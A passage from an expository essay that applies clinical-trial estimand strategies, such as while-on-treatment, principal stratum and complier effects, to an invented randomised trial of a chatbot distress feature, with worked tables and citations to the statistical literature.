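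Here S(s − 1) is the share of the arm still present and unharmed when week s begins, and h(s) is the risk of a crisis during that week among those people. A measure can lower F by making users safer, which lowers h, or by making them leave, which lowers S. When everyone who leaves does so at the start, the sum for each arm is the share who stay multiplied by their risk of a crisis: 70% × 1.0% = 0.7% with the feature, and 90% × 2.4% = 2.2% without it.

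### Harm per user still present

Dividing by the number of people who stayed adjusts for the smaller number left in the arm with the feature, but not for the absence of the 2,000 high-risk users whom the feature drove away. It gives 70/7,000, or 1.0%, with the feature and 220/9,000, or 2.4%, without it, the same figures as dropping everyone who left. Stensrud and Dukes warn that simply conditioning on an intercurrent event gives a comparison with no straightforward causal meaning.

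Dividing incident counts by time has the same flaw. Young, Stensrud and colleagues explain in *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (2018) that a difference in weekly risk among those still present may arise solely because the treatment changed who was still there.

The table adds two variations on the trial. In one, the 2,000 users whom the feature drives away keep it for six weeks before leaving. In the other, the feature drives the same people away at the start but has no effect on anyone who keeps it. Crises occur at a constant rate over the twelve weeks.

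| Arm | Harmed before leaving | Crises per 1,000 user-weeks before leaving | Harmed before or after leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 220 | 2.0 | 270 |
| Feature as in the example | 70 | 0.8 | 240 |
| Feature, with the 2,000 leaving after six weeks | 90 | 0.9 | 200 |
| Feature with no effect on those who keep it | 140 | 1.7 | 310 |

The useless feature causes 40 more crises than the plain chatbot, yet it looks protective on both while-on-treatment measures. Even if it harmed the people who keep using it, their risk would have to rise from 2% to more than 3.1% before the on-treatment count of crises exceeded the control arm's 220.

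The version that people tolerate for six weeks is better than the original, because it protects them for longer and they spend less time using the more dangerous model. It prevents 70 crises overall instead of 30. But its while-on-treatment effect is smaller, 1.3 points instead of 1.5, because some of the crises happen while the developer is still recording them.

A treatment can also lower the rate of an event while increasing the share of patients who have it. *On estimands and the analysis of adverse events* gives an example with constant daily rates, in which a treatment halves the rate of a side effect and cuts the rate of a competing event to a quarter. The share of patients who eventually have the side effect first rises from half to two thirds, because treated patients remain at risk for longer. At the example's rates, the share who have had the side effect becomes higher in the treated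 group after about three months. A chatbot feature that made each week of use safer and also kept people from leaving could likewise lead to more incidents on the platform.

In the extreme case, a feature that drove off all 10,000 users on the first day would score 0 crises against 220. Young and colleagues use a similar example, a prostate cancer treatment that immediately kills every patient through heart disease and so "prevents" all deaths from prostate cancer. In a real trial of high-dose estrogen that they also analyse, prostate cancer killed 26 of the 125 patients on estrogen and 35 of the 127 on placebo, but other causes killed 63 and 54, so 89 died in each arm. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* (2022) raises the same problem for a trial that counted fainting episodes, where the difference between the arms might be due only to an effect on mortality.

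### Incident logs adopt the strategy silently

A developer that counts incidents only on its own platform is using the while-on-treatment strategy, whether or not it states this in its protocol. Suppose its logs record every crisis among current users and none among people who have moved to a rival. The logs would show 220 crises without the feature and 70 with it, so the developer could truthfully report that crises on its platform were 68% lower, although they were only 11% lower among everyone in the trial. It could give the wrong impression without hiding anything, because its records never included the other 170 crises.

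Incident logs don't exactly match the while-on-treatment strategy, because they also record crises that happen after users switch the feature off and keep chatting. The trial counts those users as having left, so a developer that wants a while-on-treatment estimate has to exclude these crises, since including them would mix two strategies.

Drug trials have long had this problem with side effects. In cancer trials, investigators often stop recording side effects 30 days after the disease progresses, so a drug that delays progression for longer gives patients more time to report them. *On estimands and the analysis of adverse events* warns that comparing the simple proportions of patients with side effects is then "biased in favour of the inferior treatment". Incident logs can similarly favour a chatbot feature that people quickly abandon, because there is less time to record incidents while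 they use it.

Counting crises for 30 days after users leave would help a little. It would add about 61 crises in the measure arm and 18 in the control arm, shrinking the measured fall from 1.5 points to 1.1. But the developer would have to follow people who have left, and if it can do that for a month, it might as well do it for twelve weeks.

### Harms that can happen only during use

E9(R1) includes the while on treatment strategy with good reason, because some questions concern only the period before the intercurrent event. The FDA edition mentions the risk of an adverse drug reaction while a patient is exposed to the drug, and the relief of symptoms in terminally ill patients before they die.

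Harmful text produced by the chatbot is a comparable case. If the outcome is whether this model ever gives a user instructions for self-harm, it cannot occur after the user leaves, because the model is no longer writing to that person. Text from a rival's model is a different outcome. The while-on-treatment strategy then excludes no relevant events, and incident logs are the right data source.

The comparison still depends on how many users leave each arm. Suppose both versions of the chatbot produce such text in one conversation out of 10,000, and each user who stays has 60 conversations during the trial. The control arm would have 54 harmful replies and the measure arm 42, although the model behaves identically in both. Dividing by the number of conversations removes this difference, but it would not be enough if the users who left were also the most likely to ask about self-harm. A developer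 interested only in the model's behaviour could avoid the problem by sending both versions the same prompts, with no users involved.

Drug regulators have generally accepted while-on-treatment figures for side effects, while agencies that advise health systems on what to pay for tend to want treatment-policy figures. One argument for the regulators' practice is that it is cautious to leave out the time after patients stop a drug, because including it can dilute the drug's harm and make the drug look safer than it is. With a safety measure the incentives are reversed, because the developer hopes to show less harm, and leaving out what happened after people left can make the reduction look bigger.

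E9(R1) calls for particular care when the intercurrent event is more common in one arm than the other, because a treatment may change how long people stay on it. A while-on-treatment estimate should usually come with the distribution of times to the intercurrent event. For the distress feature, the developer would publish a curve for each arm showing the share of users who had left by each week. The curves would jump to 30% and 10% on the first day, so readers would know not to take the 1.5 points at face value.

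### Is it an estimand at all?

Hernán and colleagues object that "use only the data from before the intercurrent event" describes an estimator but doesn't specify which causal effect the analyst is estimating. They then try to infer which effect would fit. If the analyst treats people who stop as though their follow-up had merely ended, the implied question is what would happen if everyone continued, and the calculation assumes that those who stopped had the same risk as those who did not.

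For the distress feature, that calculation gives the 1.0% and 2.4% per user still present. The objection is right about those figures, which approximate a hypothetical effect under an assumption that is false in the example because high-risk users leave more often.

It does not apply to the 0.7% and 2.2%. Deng and colleagues use potential outcomes to define the cumulative incidence as the share of all users who would have a crisis before leaving if everyone were assigned to a given arm. Both shares describe the same population and are fixed before anyone collects data. If records are complete up to the time each user leaves, randomisation is enough to estimate the difference between the shares. Young and colleagues, including Hernán, call this kind of difference a total effect. Hernán and colleagues themselves list the total effect among the ways to handle competing events, and define it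 by counting the outcome as absent for anyone who has the competing event. An on-platform count does the same for users who leave.

The while-on-treatment strategy can define an estimand, but its name does not identify the calculation a trial has used. Specialists also disagree about which calculations fit the strategy. *Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)* (2024) treats an event as competing if it stops the recording of a side effect and patients would see it as part of their illness or treatment. *Time-to-event estimands and loss to follow-up in oncology* reports no general agreement that a competing-events model implements the while-on-treatment strategy, and suggests that it might be a separate strategy. Drury and colleagues find the label ambiguous and prefer to think of it as "while the IE [intercurrent event] has not occurred". A protocol for a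 chatbot trial should therefore state whether users who leave count as unharmed or drop out of the calculation.

Hernán and colleagues' doubts about relevance are harder to answer. Death rules out a later crisis, but a user who moves to another model can still have one outside the first company's platform. Young and colleagues discuss a closer parallel, a treatment that reduces hospital-acquired infections by getting patients discharged sooner. They think a doctor or patient might not much mind that the treatment works this way. But a discharged patient has at least escaped the hospital's germs, whereas 2,000 users of the distress feature went somewhere more dangerous.

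The choice of strategy matters much less when the intercurrent event is rare and about equally common in both arms. Deng and colleagues reanalysed LEADER, a trial of the diabetes drug liraglutide in 9,340 patients, with deaths from other causes as the intercurrent event. Major cardiovascular events occurred in 608 patients on liraglutide and 694 on placebo, while 137 and 133 died of other causes before having one. The while-on-treatment, composite, hypothetical and principal stratum estimates all favoured the drug and differed little. Deng and colleagues warn that the while-on-treatment effect is hard to interpret when the risk of the intercurrent event differs systematically between arms, such as when 30% of users leave one arm and 10% leave the other.

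### What on-platform counts allow a developer to say

The developer could say, "Over twelve weeks, 0.7% of users given the feature had a crisis needing emergency care while still using it, compared with 2.2% of users of the plain chatbot. 30% of the first group and 10% of the second left, all at the start of the trial. We did not count crises after people left." The developer could not say that the feature prevented 150 crises or made its users two thirds less likely to have one.

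## Principal stratum: the effect on users who would keep the measure

Part of the fall in harms counted on the platform comes from users the feature has driven away. The principal stratum strategy leaves those users out of both arms and measures the effect among users who would stay with or without the feature.

### Sorting users by what they would do in both arms

For each user, L(1) records whether the user would leave with the feature, and L(0) records whether the user would leave without it. A principal stratum is a group of users who share the same pair of values. Stensrud and Dukes credit the term to the statisticians Frangakis and Rubin.

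| Principal stratum | L(1) | L(0) | Users per arm | Risk: control | Risk: measure | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in either arm | 0 | 0 | 7,000 | 2% | 1% | −1.0 points |
| Driven away by the measure | 1 | 0 | 2,000 | 4% | 6% | +2.0 points |
| Leave in either arm | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| Leave only in the control arm | 0 | 1 | 0 | – | – | – |

For users who would stay in either arm, the estimand is

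E[Y(1) − Y(0) | L(1) = 0, L(0) = 0] = 1.0% − 2.0% = −1.0 points

The coin toss decides which of a user's two values occurs, but it doesn't change the pair. A stratum is therefore like a characteristic that users had before the trial, such as age. As *Hard, harder, hardest* explains, assignment is still random within it, so the 7,000 users in one arm are comparable to the 7,000 in the other.

The effect in this stratum is smaller than the 1.3-point effect if nobody left, because the 3,000 users outside the stratum are at higher risk and would gain 2 points each by keeping the feature. The FDA edition warns against presenting the effect in a stratum as the effect that would occur if everyone could continue.

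The guideline also allows a looser definition, such as all patients who can tolerate the new drug, whatever they would do on the control treatment. For the distress feature, this means everyone with L(1) = 0. In the example, these are the same 7,000 people. If some users would leave the plain chatbot but stay with the feature, the looser group would include them, and part of the feature's benefit in this group would come from keeping them off riskier models.

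### Why the users who stayed are the wrong comparison

Comparing the people who stayed in each arm gives a fall of 1.4 points. This overstates the effect in the stratum by 0.4 points, because only those who stayed in the control arm still include the 2,000 high-risk users.

Stensrud and Dukes discuss a drug trial in which the same mistake would make a treatment look worse. Finasteride reduced the rate of prostate cancer, but the men who developed cancer on finasteride had more aggressive tumours, on average, than those who developed it on placebo. The drug may not have made any tumour more aggressive. If it prevented only mild cancers, the remaining cancers would be more aggressive on average.

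### What the counts can show

Suppose the feature may make some users leave but never keeps anyone from leaving. Statisticians call this kind of assumption monotonicity. Everyone who stayed with the feature would then have stayed without it, so the 7,000 stayers in the measure arm are exactly the stratum, and their risk is 1.0%.

*Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* applies the same reasoning to deaths in a trial of telecare. If telecare never causes a death, people who survive without it would also have survived with it. The paper describes this assumption as plausible because telecare aims to improve wellbeing. Monotonicity is less plausible for the distress feature, since the feature might keep some users who would otherwise leave. Without monotonicity, the stratum could contain from 6,000 to 7,000 people per arm, and the effect could range from a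 fall of 3.7 points to a rise of 1.2.

The 9,000 stayers in the control arm had 220 crises. Even with monotonicity, nobody can tell how many of those crises occurred among the 7,000 who would also have stayed with the feature and how many among the 2,000 who would have left.

| Assumption about the 2,000 on the plain chatbot | Their crises | Crises among the 7,000 | Risk of the 7,000 | Effect of the feature |
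|---|---|---|---|---|
| They had no crises | 0 | 220 | 3.1% | −2.1 points |
| They had the same risk as the 7,000 | 49 | 171 | 2.4% | −1.4 points |
| They had a 4% risk (the truth in the example) | 80 | 140 | 2.0% | −1.0 points |
| They had as many crises as after being driven away | 120 | 100 | 1.4% | −0.4 points |
| They had a 7.5% risk | 150 | 70 | 1.0% | 0 |
| They had all the crises | 220 | 0 | 0% | +1.0 points |

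The counts alone therefore show only that the effect lies between a fall of 2.1 points and a rise of 1.0, and a bigger trial would not narrow this range.

Two modest assumptions narrow the range a good deal. If the 2,000 were at least as likely to have a crisis as the 7,000, the fall is at most 1.4 points. The naive comparison of stayers gives exactly 1.4 points because it treats the two groups as equally risky. If moving to another model made leavers no safer, the 2,000 had at most 120 crises on the plain chatbot, so the fall is at least 0.4 points. The figure of 120 is the difference between the 170 crises that the measure arm's 3,000 leavers had after leaving and the 50 that the control arm's 1,000 leavers had. A developer can calculate it only if it keeps recording crises after people leave.

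Analysts often try to get a single number by adjusting for what they knew about people at the start. The questionnaire in the hypothetical section sorted users perfectly, so analysts could have identified the stratum at enrolment. Suppose instead that it mislabels 10% of the 7,000 as distressed and 10% of everyone else as calm. Adjusting for the label lowers the estimated control risk of the 7,000 from 2.4% to 2.2%, and the estimated reduction in risk from 1.4 points to 1.2. The estimate is still too high because, among people with the same label, those whom the feature would drive away are at higher risk.

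Vansteelandt and Van Lancker expect this sort of failure in most drug trials, because whether someone keeps taking a drug depends on personality and habits, which blood tests don't record. They criticise another common assumption more strongly, that a patient's behaviour on one treatment is unrelated, given the baseline data, to the same patient's behaviour on the other. This assumption would be false if a treatment changed nothing, because each patient would then behave the same way in both arms. Applied to the distress feature without any baseline data, it would put the share of users who would stay whichever arm they were in at 70% × 90%, or 63%, when the true share is 70%.

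### The complier average causal effect

Another method avoids the question of who stayed in the control arm. It estimates the effect on compliers, who use a treatment only if assigned to it. Control users cannot get the distress feature, so the compliers here are the same 7,000 users who would keep it if they had it. Imbens and Angrist (1994) named this effect the local average treatment effect, and trial statisticians usually call it the complier average causal effect.

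The derivation starts from the treatment policy effect, which is an average over people who would keep the feature and people who would drop it:

effect of assignment = (share who keep it × effect on them) + (share who drop it × effect on them)

The method then assumes that being assigned the feature makes no difference to people who drop it. This is the exclusion restriction. It removes the last term, and dividing by the share of keepers leaves the effect on compliers. *Framework for Instrumental Variables* gives the resulting formula, the intention-to-treat effect divided by the compliance rate. Here that is

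−0.3 / 0.7 = −0.43 points

The true effect on these people is −1.0. The formula misses more than half of it because the exclusion restriction is false. The feature drives 2,000 of the 3,000 droppers to a riskier model, and the average risk of the 3,000 rises from 4.3% to 5.7%. With that term put back, the equation balances:

−0.3 = 0.7 × (−1.0) + 0.3 × (+1.33)

Dividing by 0.7 counts the harm to the droppers as part of the effect on the people who kept the feature. It amounts to assuming that the 2,000 would have had their 120 crises on the plain chatbot too, as in the row of the table with an effect of −0.4.

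The error depends on where people go. If the other model exposed the 2,000 to a 9% risk, the treatment policy effect would be a rise of 0.3 points and the formula would give a rise of 0.43, although the feature would still halve the risk of everyone who kept it. If they went somewhere safer than the plain chatbot, with a risk of 3%, the formula would exaggerate the benefit, giving a fall of 1.3 points. The formula's result always has the same sign as the treatment policy estimate, because it only divides that estimate by a positive number.

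Economists know this weakness well. Jones, in *The Economics of Exclusion Restrictions in IV Models*, argues that in some common settings the exclusion restriction is likely to fail among people whose use of a treatment does not depend on assignment, and that the result then no longer describes compliers. Medical statisticians have tended to worry less. Tchetgen Tchetgen, a panellist at the *University of Pennsylvania 11th annual conference on statistical issues in clinical trials*, called compliers a less problematic stratum than most, because researchers can identify the effect on them under reasonable assumptions when the control arm has no access to the treatment and the trial is double-blind. A distress feature meets the access condition but not the blinding condition, because users can see the message that directs them to a helpline, and some leave because of it.

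Kelly and colleagues ask for both effects. They recommend the intention-to-treat effect for policy questions about deploying AI at scale, where uptake varies, and the complier effect for people who engage with the system. In their glossary, they explain that researchers estimate the complier effect by using random assignment as an instrument for actual use, but they don't give the exclusion restriction there.

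The omission matters less for the trials they have in mind, because a programmer who receives an AI assistant and never opens it will probably write much the same code as without it. Even there, the threshold for compliance can cause problems. Kelly and colleagues give the example of counting people as compliant if they use the assigned tool for more than 80% of tasks. Someone who uses it for 70% then counts as a non-complier, although the tool has surely affected their work. The restriction fails more seriously in a safety trial, because people who reject a safeguard may replace it with something worse. A developer that reports −0.43 should say that the estimate assumes this doesn't happen, or use it as the lower limit on the benefit when it has reason to think that leaving made nobody safer.

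### A third arm that only interrupts

Stensrud and Dukes suggest thinking of a treatment as components that a future trial could assign separately. One part of the distress feature interrupts the conversation, which drives people away, and another refers them to human help, which prevents crises. A developer could add a third arm of 10,000 users who get the interruption without the referral.

If the bare interruption drives away exactly the same people as the full feature, 7,000 users will stay in each arm, and the two groups can be compared fairly because they contain the same kind of people. If the interruption alone also neither helps nor harms anyone who stays, there would be 140 crises in its group and 70 in the full-feature group, which gives the missing 1.0 points without bounds.

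The third arm is ethically difficult. It would have 310 crises, 40 more than the plain chatbot, because it would send 2,000 people to a riskier model without any offsetting benefit. The design suits features with milder side effects, or a short test in which researchers count how many people leave and end it before many are at risk.

### Can anyone use an effect on people nobody can identify?

Hernán and colleagues reject the strategy because no one can identify the members of a principal stratum in the real world. The effect is therefore "of no direct relevance for decision makers". A developer can turn the feature on for users in one country or users over 30, but not for "users who would stay in either arm".

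Dawid and Didelez (2012), in *Imagine a Can Opener*, go further and doubt that the stratum exists. They compare the method to the old joke about a mathematician who, stranded on an island with only tinned tuna, imagines a can opener. A researcher who puts someone in a stratum assumes that there is a settled fact about how that person would react to either assignment. There might be such a fact for an ideally rational agent with known preferences, but real people often react differently from how they said they would. Whether someone turns off the distress feature may depend on whether the first helpline message arrives during an argument or on a quiet evening. If so, each user has only a probability of staying, and researchers can't sort users into those who would stay and those who would leave.

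This objection is persuasive about individuals, but the question can still be useful. Dawid and Didelez themselves allow that compliers, if they exist, could be of direct interest in drug trials, because doctors can encourage patients to take a drug but not force them. *Rejoinder to Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification* adds that compliers are the only people in an experiment who can be observed both with and without the treatment. In the distress-feature trial, the effect on the 7,000 at least concerns people who used the feature. No high-risk user keeps it, so any figure for its effect on them comes from a model.

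Another panellist at the Pennsylvania conference, Mehrotra, disagreed that statisticians should avoid principal strata. He had used one for the primary analysis of a major vaccine trial. The panel's example was a vaccine's effect on the amount of HIV in the blood of people who would become infected whether or not they were vaccinated. Uninfected people have no HIV to measure, so it is hard to avoid restricting the analysis to some group. A chatbot trial has less need for such a restriction, because it can still record crises among people who leave.

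The strategy is easiest to justify for a user who is deciding whether to switch the feature on and might reasonably want to know what it will do for people who keep it. Vansteelandt and Van Lancker consider a similar question from patients, who ask what to expect "if I can tolerate the treatment and continue to take it". They reply that the stratum effect describes people who would have adhered in a blinded trial, who may not be the people who adhere in ordinary life. Hearing the answer could also change who adheres.

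For the distress feature, a user also needs to know what happens if the guess is wrong. Take someone who would certainly stay on the plain chatbot and who has a probability q of keeping the feature. Using the average effects in the example, switching it on changes that person's risk by

q × (−1.0) + (1 − q) × (+2.0) = 2 − 3q points

The 1.0-point effect alone would be a poor basis for advising a user, because the feature lowers the risk only if q is above two thirds. A user who is only slightly more likely than not to keep it would do better without it, unless they resolve to turn it off and stay on the plain chatbot if it becomes annoying.

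### Offering the feature to likely keepers

A developer can't observe who belongs to the stratum, but it can instead report the effect on a group defined by characteristics it can observe. *An application of principal stratification to control for institutionalization at follow-up* (2008), a study of young people in substance abuse treatment, acknowledges that its strata may mean little to the people who run such programmes, and proposes describing their members by characteristics measured at the start. Stensrud and Dukes suggest using baseline data to estimate each person's probability of belonging to the stratum, known as a principal score, and reporting the effect on people with similar scores.

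The imperfect questionnaire gives two such groups. The counts below assume that risk depends only on a user's type and not on the label.

| Label at enrolment | Users per arm | Would keep the feature | Harmed: control | Harmed: measure | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 6,600 | 95% | 139 | 80 | −0.9 points |
| Distressed | 3,400 | 21% | 131 | 160 | +0.9 points |

These are treatment policy effects within groups fixed before the trial began, so randomisation is enough to estimate them once the outcomes are complete. Turning the feature on only for calm users would prevent 59 crises per 10,000 users instead of 30. But that would withhold a distress feature from distressed people, which suggests that redesigning the feature would be better. The trial would probably detect the fall in crises among calm users but have only about a 40% chance of detecting the rise among distressed ones.

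Vansteelandt and Van Lancker doubt that such scores help in medicine, because doctors will rarely have them available when they prescribe. A chatbot company could calculate one for every user at sign-up, so the objection is weaker here. Stensrud and Dukes point out that a score contains no information beyond the baseline data used to calculate it. A developer with good baseline data can therefore ask which users benefit without mentioning strata.

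### Wording a claim about keepers

A developer that followed everyone could write, "Of the users given the feature, 70% kept it. Among people who would stay with our chatbot with or without the feature, we estimate that it lowered the twelve-week risk of a crisis needing emergency care by 0.4 to 1.4 percentage points, to 1.0%. This assumes that the feature kept nobody who would otherwise have left, that those it drove away were at least as much at risk as those who stayed, and that leaving made nobody safer." The range would have to be wider to allow for chance. The claim should include the 70% because the FDA edition recommends reporting the size of the stratum where it is available. The developer could not promise this benefit to a new user, because the feature may drive that user away.

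## Harm from unrelated causes

Like users leaving, harm unrelated to the chatbot complicates a count of crises. A severe reaction to a new medicine can cause a crisis that would have happened with or without the distress feature, and the trial still counts it. A user who dies in a road accident cannot have a later crisis.

### Two hundred more crises in each arm

Suppose that 200 more users in each arm have a crisis that the feature could not have affected.

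| | Measure arm | Control arm | Difference | Risk ratio | Users needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 240 (2.4%) | 270 (2.7%) | −0.3 points | 0.89 | 43,000 |
| With 200 more in each arm | 440 (4.4%) | 470 (4.7%) | −0.3 points | 0.94 | 76,000 |

Random assignment gives both arms the same expected number of extra crises, so these cancel out of the difference but not the ratio. The feature still prevents 30 crises per 10,000 users, but out of 470 instead of 270, so the relative reduction falls from 11% to 6%.

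Randomisation removes the bias from background harm but not the noise. One arm might have 188 background crises and the other 209. A gap of about 20 is typical, and the effect to be detected is only 30. With 10,000 users per arm, this noise lowers the chance of detecting that effect from 27% to 17%.

A developer that wants to remove a safeguard can benefit from this dilution. Suppose its protocol accepts any relative increase in risk below 10%. In the original example, removing the feature raises the risk from 2.4% to 2.7%, an increase of 12.5%, so the change fails. With the background crises included, the risk rises from 4.4% to 4.7%, an increase of 6.8%, so the change passes. A broader outcome, such as "any emergency visit", would make passing even easier. A limit on the absolute difference in risk prevents this, because 30 more people per 10,000 have a crisis in both cases.

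### Asking reviewers to remove the unrelated cases

If reviewers could pick out the 200 background crises in each arm without error, the trial would need 33,000 fewer users per arm. Doctors in drug trials have long tried to do something similar by judging whether each adverse event was related to the treatment. According to *Statistical controversies in clinical research* (2017), they base this on the patient's history and other illnesses, and on what they know about the drug's safety.

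Doctors are poor at judging whether a treatment caused an adverse event. *Adverse event (AE) attribution in symptom intervention and cancer prevention trials* (2016) cites a study of two cancer trials in which doctors attributed half of the adverse events in the placebo arms to the study drug, which those patients had never taken. *Statistical controversies in clinical research* found the same kind of error in other placebo-controlled trials and recommends abandoning these judgements wherever a double-blind comparison with placebo can show which events are related to the drug. *CONSORT Harms 2022 statement, explanation, and elaboration* (Junqueira, Zorzela and colleagues, 2023), a guideline on reporting harms in trials, warns that causation may be hard to determine and that reviewers who know which treatment a patient received may be biased. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* asks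 trials to report all adverse events, including those that may result from the illness rather than the treatment.

It would be hard to hide the treatment from reviewers of chatbot transcripts. The feature's helpline message appears in the conversation, and even if the developer deletes it, the user may have replied, "Stop sending me that number." Even a small bias in their judgments would matter. If reviewers removed all the background crises correctly but also removed one in ten of the measure arm's other 240 crises, the estimated fall in risk would be 0.54 points instead of 0.3.

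Blind reviewers may not help much either. Suppose they treat both arms alike, but keep only 80% of the crises that should count and half of those that should not. They would report 292 crises in the measure arm and 316 in the control arm. The fall would shrink to 0.24 percentage points, and the trial would need about 80,000 users per arm, more than it would need without any review.

A reviewer with a transcript will tend to ask whether the chatbot caused the crisis, but the trial measures whether the feature changed the number of crises. Someone who loses a job and tells the chatbot about it might, with the feature, reach a counsellor in time. In the control arm, the same person has a crisis, and a reviewer would reasonably blame the job loss. If reviewers excluded the 70 control-arm crises that the feature would have prevented, 200 would remain, compared with 240 in the measure arm, and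 the feature would appear to do harm.

Reviewers may be even more tempted to class every crisis after a user leaves as unrelated, since the developer's chatbot was no longer involved. That would leave only the on-platform counts of 70 and 220, and would omit the 40 extra crises that the feature caused by driving people away. Reading the files more carefully would not identify those 40, because no hospital record shows which of the 120 crises among the people driven away would have happened anyway.

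### What 185 reports leave open

It is hard to judge what caused harm in individual cases, as reports from real users show. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the Human Line Project, a support group, collected accounts of mental health harm linked to chatbots through a form on its website. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 of them, 95 from the affected people themselves and 90 from relatives, partners and others. Clinicians working in pairs found descriptions consistent with delusions in 102 reports, and in 50 of these the chatbot had reportedly validated the person's beliefs. Four reports described a death by suicide.

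The clinicians agreed much better on whether some events had happened than on how they came about. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 1.00 for death by suicide and 0.74 for hospital admission, but 0.27 for harm to others, which only five reports described. It was 0.52 for whether delusions were present, 0.44 for whether the chatbot had encouraged harm, and 0.35 for whether this was the first sign of a new mental illness. This last question is important for judging cause, because a person who was already ill might have got worse without a chatbot.

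Even perfect agreement would not have shown whether chatbot use caused the harm. More than half of the reports mentioned isolation, and companionship was the most common reason for using a chatbot. Loneliness may lead a person to use a chatbot, or a chatbot may draw a person away from other people, and a brief account written afterwards will seldom show which came first. Onset dates cluster in mid-2025, soon after OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made one of its models too sycophantic, but chatbot use was also growing. In potential-outcomes notation, each report describes Y(1), the outcome with chatbot use, but not Y(0), the outcome the same person would have had without it.

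Morrin and colleagues call their findings "preliminary signal detection" and draw no conclusion about causes or prevalence. The reports are still worth collecting because they suggest harms that a trial should measure, such as delusions and job loss, and that a developer counting only emergency care would miss. Junqueira and colleagues also consider unprompted reports a useful complement to systematic measurement, especially for unexpected harms.

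### Blinded review with fixed rules

Review works better when the reviewers have an easier question to answer. *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?* describes how doctors at each hospital in a stroke trial first assess the outcome and then send material such as brain scans to a central team of experts. These experts decide whether the patient had a stroke, which they can do without knowing the treatment, and the analysis normally uses their verdict.

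How much blinded review helps depends on whether the first assessors knew which treatment each participant received. *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* cites earlier reviews in which unblinded assessment exaggerated treatment effects by 27% to 68%, depending on the type of outcome. *Assessment of the End Point Adjudication Process* reports that independent review barely changed the results of POINT, a stroke-prevention trial with 4,881 patients, and attributes this to good blinding and training. A trial of a visible chatbot feature is more like the unblinded trials, so blinded review would help it more than it helped POINT.

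It is also at greater risk from review, because reviewers can discard real events when records are incomplete. *Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials* found that central review made little difference to estimated effects on cardiovascular death, but more to those on hospital admissions for heart failure. In the PARAGON-HF trial, the result was borderline with the reviewed admissions and nominally positive with those reported by local doctors. For the distress feature, incomplete records would be most common among people who had left, and three times as many people leave the measure arm as the other arm.

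A sensible protocol would therefore give reviewers no transcripts and remove every mention of a chatbot from the hospital records they see. Reviewers would decide whether each record shows a crisis that needed emergency care, using the same rule for events before and after a user leaves. They could exclude a few types of event, listed in the protocol in advance, that the feature could not plausibly affect, such as reactions to medicines. This could achieve much of the reduction of 33,000 users per arm.

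The developer should also publish the number of exclusions in each arm. If the rule removes only background harm, the numbers should be about equal. Counts of 200 and 260 would differ by about three times the typical chance gap, which would suggest that reviewers were excluding crises that the feature had caused or prevented.

### When another event makes the outcome impossible

Hernán and colleagues sort intercurrent events roughly into two types, departures from the treatment and competing events, after which the outcome cannot occur. Leaving is a departure from the treatment, and death in an accident is a competing event. There are at least three ways to define a measure's effect when competing events happen.

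The total effect compares the risk of a crisis in the two arms as things stand, and counts anyone who dies first as not having had one. The controlled direct effect compares the risks in a scenario where somebody has prevented all the competing deaths. With D = 0 meaning that nobody dies first, it is

E[Y(1, D = 0)] − E[Y(0, D = 0)]

Stensrud, Young and colleagues (2019) introduced the separable direct effect in *Separable Effects for Causal Inference in the Presence of Competing Events*. It requires the measure to have two components, one that acts on the outcome and another on the competing event. The separable direct effect is the first component's effect on the outcome when the second stays fixed.

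The choice of estimand hardly matters for accidents in a twelve-week trial. If 1% of users in each arm died at random on the first day, the total effect of the distress feature would be a fall of 0.297 points and the controlled direct effect a fall of 0.3. Young and colleagues use deaths in car accidents as their example of a competing event that we can reasonably assume a treatment doesn't affect. Under that assumption, those deaths contribute nothing to the total effect.

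The three effects can differ widely when deaths are common and the measure changes the number of deaths. A second invented trial tests a safety measure in a chatbot for people with serious illnesses, following 1,000 users in each arm for a year. When the measure detects distress, it offers counselling and arranges a medical check. Half the users in each arm are frail. The medical check cuts the share of frail users who die before having any crisis from 40% to 20%. Among frail users who survive, counselling cuts the risk of a crisis from 20% to 16%. The other 500 users in each arm all survive, and 4% of them have a crisis with or without the measure.

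The table gives the number of crises per 1,000 users for each combination of the two components.

| | No medical check | Medical check |
|---|---|---|
| No counselling | 80 | 100 |
| Counselling | 68 | 84 |

The trial includes only two of these four groups: the control arm, with 80 crises, and the full-measure arm, with 84. The total effect is therefore a rise of 0.4 points, even though counselling works. The medical check keeps 100 more frail people alive, and 16 of them go on to have a crisis, which is more than the 12 crises that counselling prevents among frail people who would have survived without the check.

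If nobody died, there would be 120 crises without the measure and 100 with it, so the controlled direct effect is a fall of 2.0 points. The separable direct effect of counselling is a fall of 1.2 points without a medical check (from 80 crises to 68) and 1.6 points with one (from 100 to 84).

### Matching the effects to the five strategies

| Effect | Closest E9(R1) strategy | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|
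| Total effect | While on treatment, here "while alive" | +0.4 points |
| Controlled direct effect | Hypothetical | −2.0 points |
| Separable direct effect | None of the five | −1.2 or −1.6 points |
| Effect among those who would survive in either arm | Principal stratum | −1.5 points |
| Total effect on "crisis or death" | Composite | −9.6 points |

The treatment policy strategy is missing because it counts outcomes after the intercurrent event, and a person who has died can have no later outcomes. In *Estimand framework and intercurrent events handling for clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes*, Fang and Jin (2025) reserve this strategy for events that don't rule out the outcome. They propose adding a sixth strategy, called "competing risk", for events that do.

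The first row holds only if the people who died stay in the denominator. Hernán and colleagues instead match "while alive" to the controlled direct effect, which fits an analysis that excludes those people. The figure for the principal stratum assumes that the medical check never kills anyone, and that frail people whom it saves have the same risk of a crisis as other frail people. The separable direct effect does not belong in the list because it changes the treatment without intervening on the competing event. It is most similar to the earlier hypothetical scenario in which the distress feature helps as much as before but causes nobody to leave.

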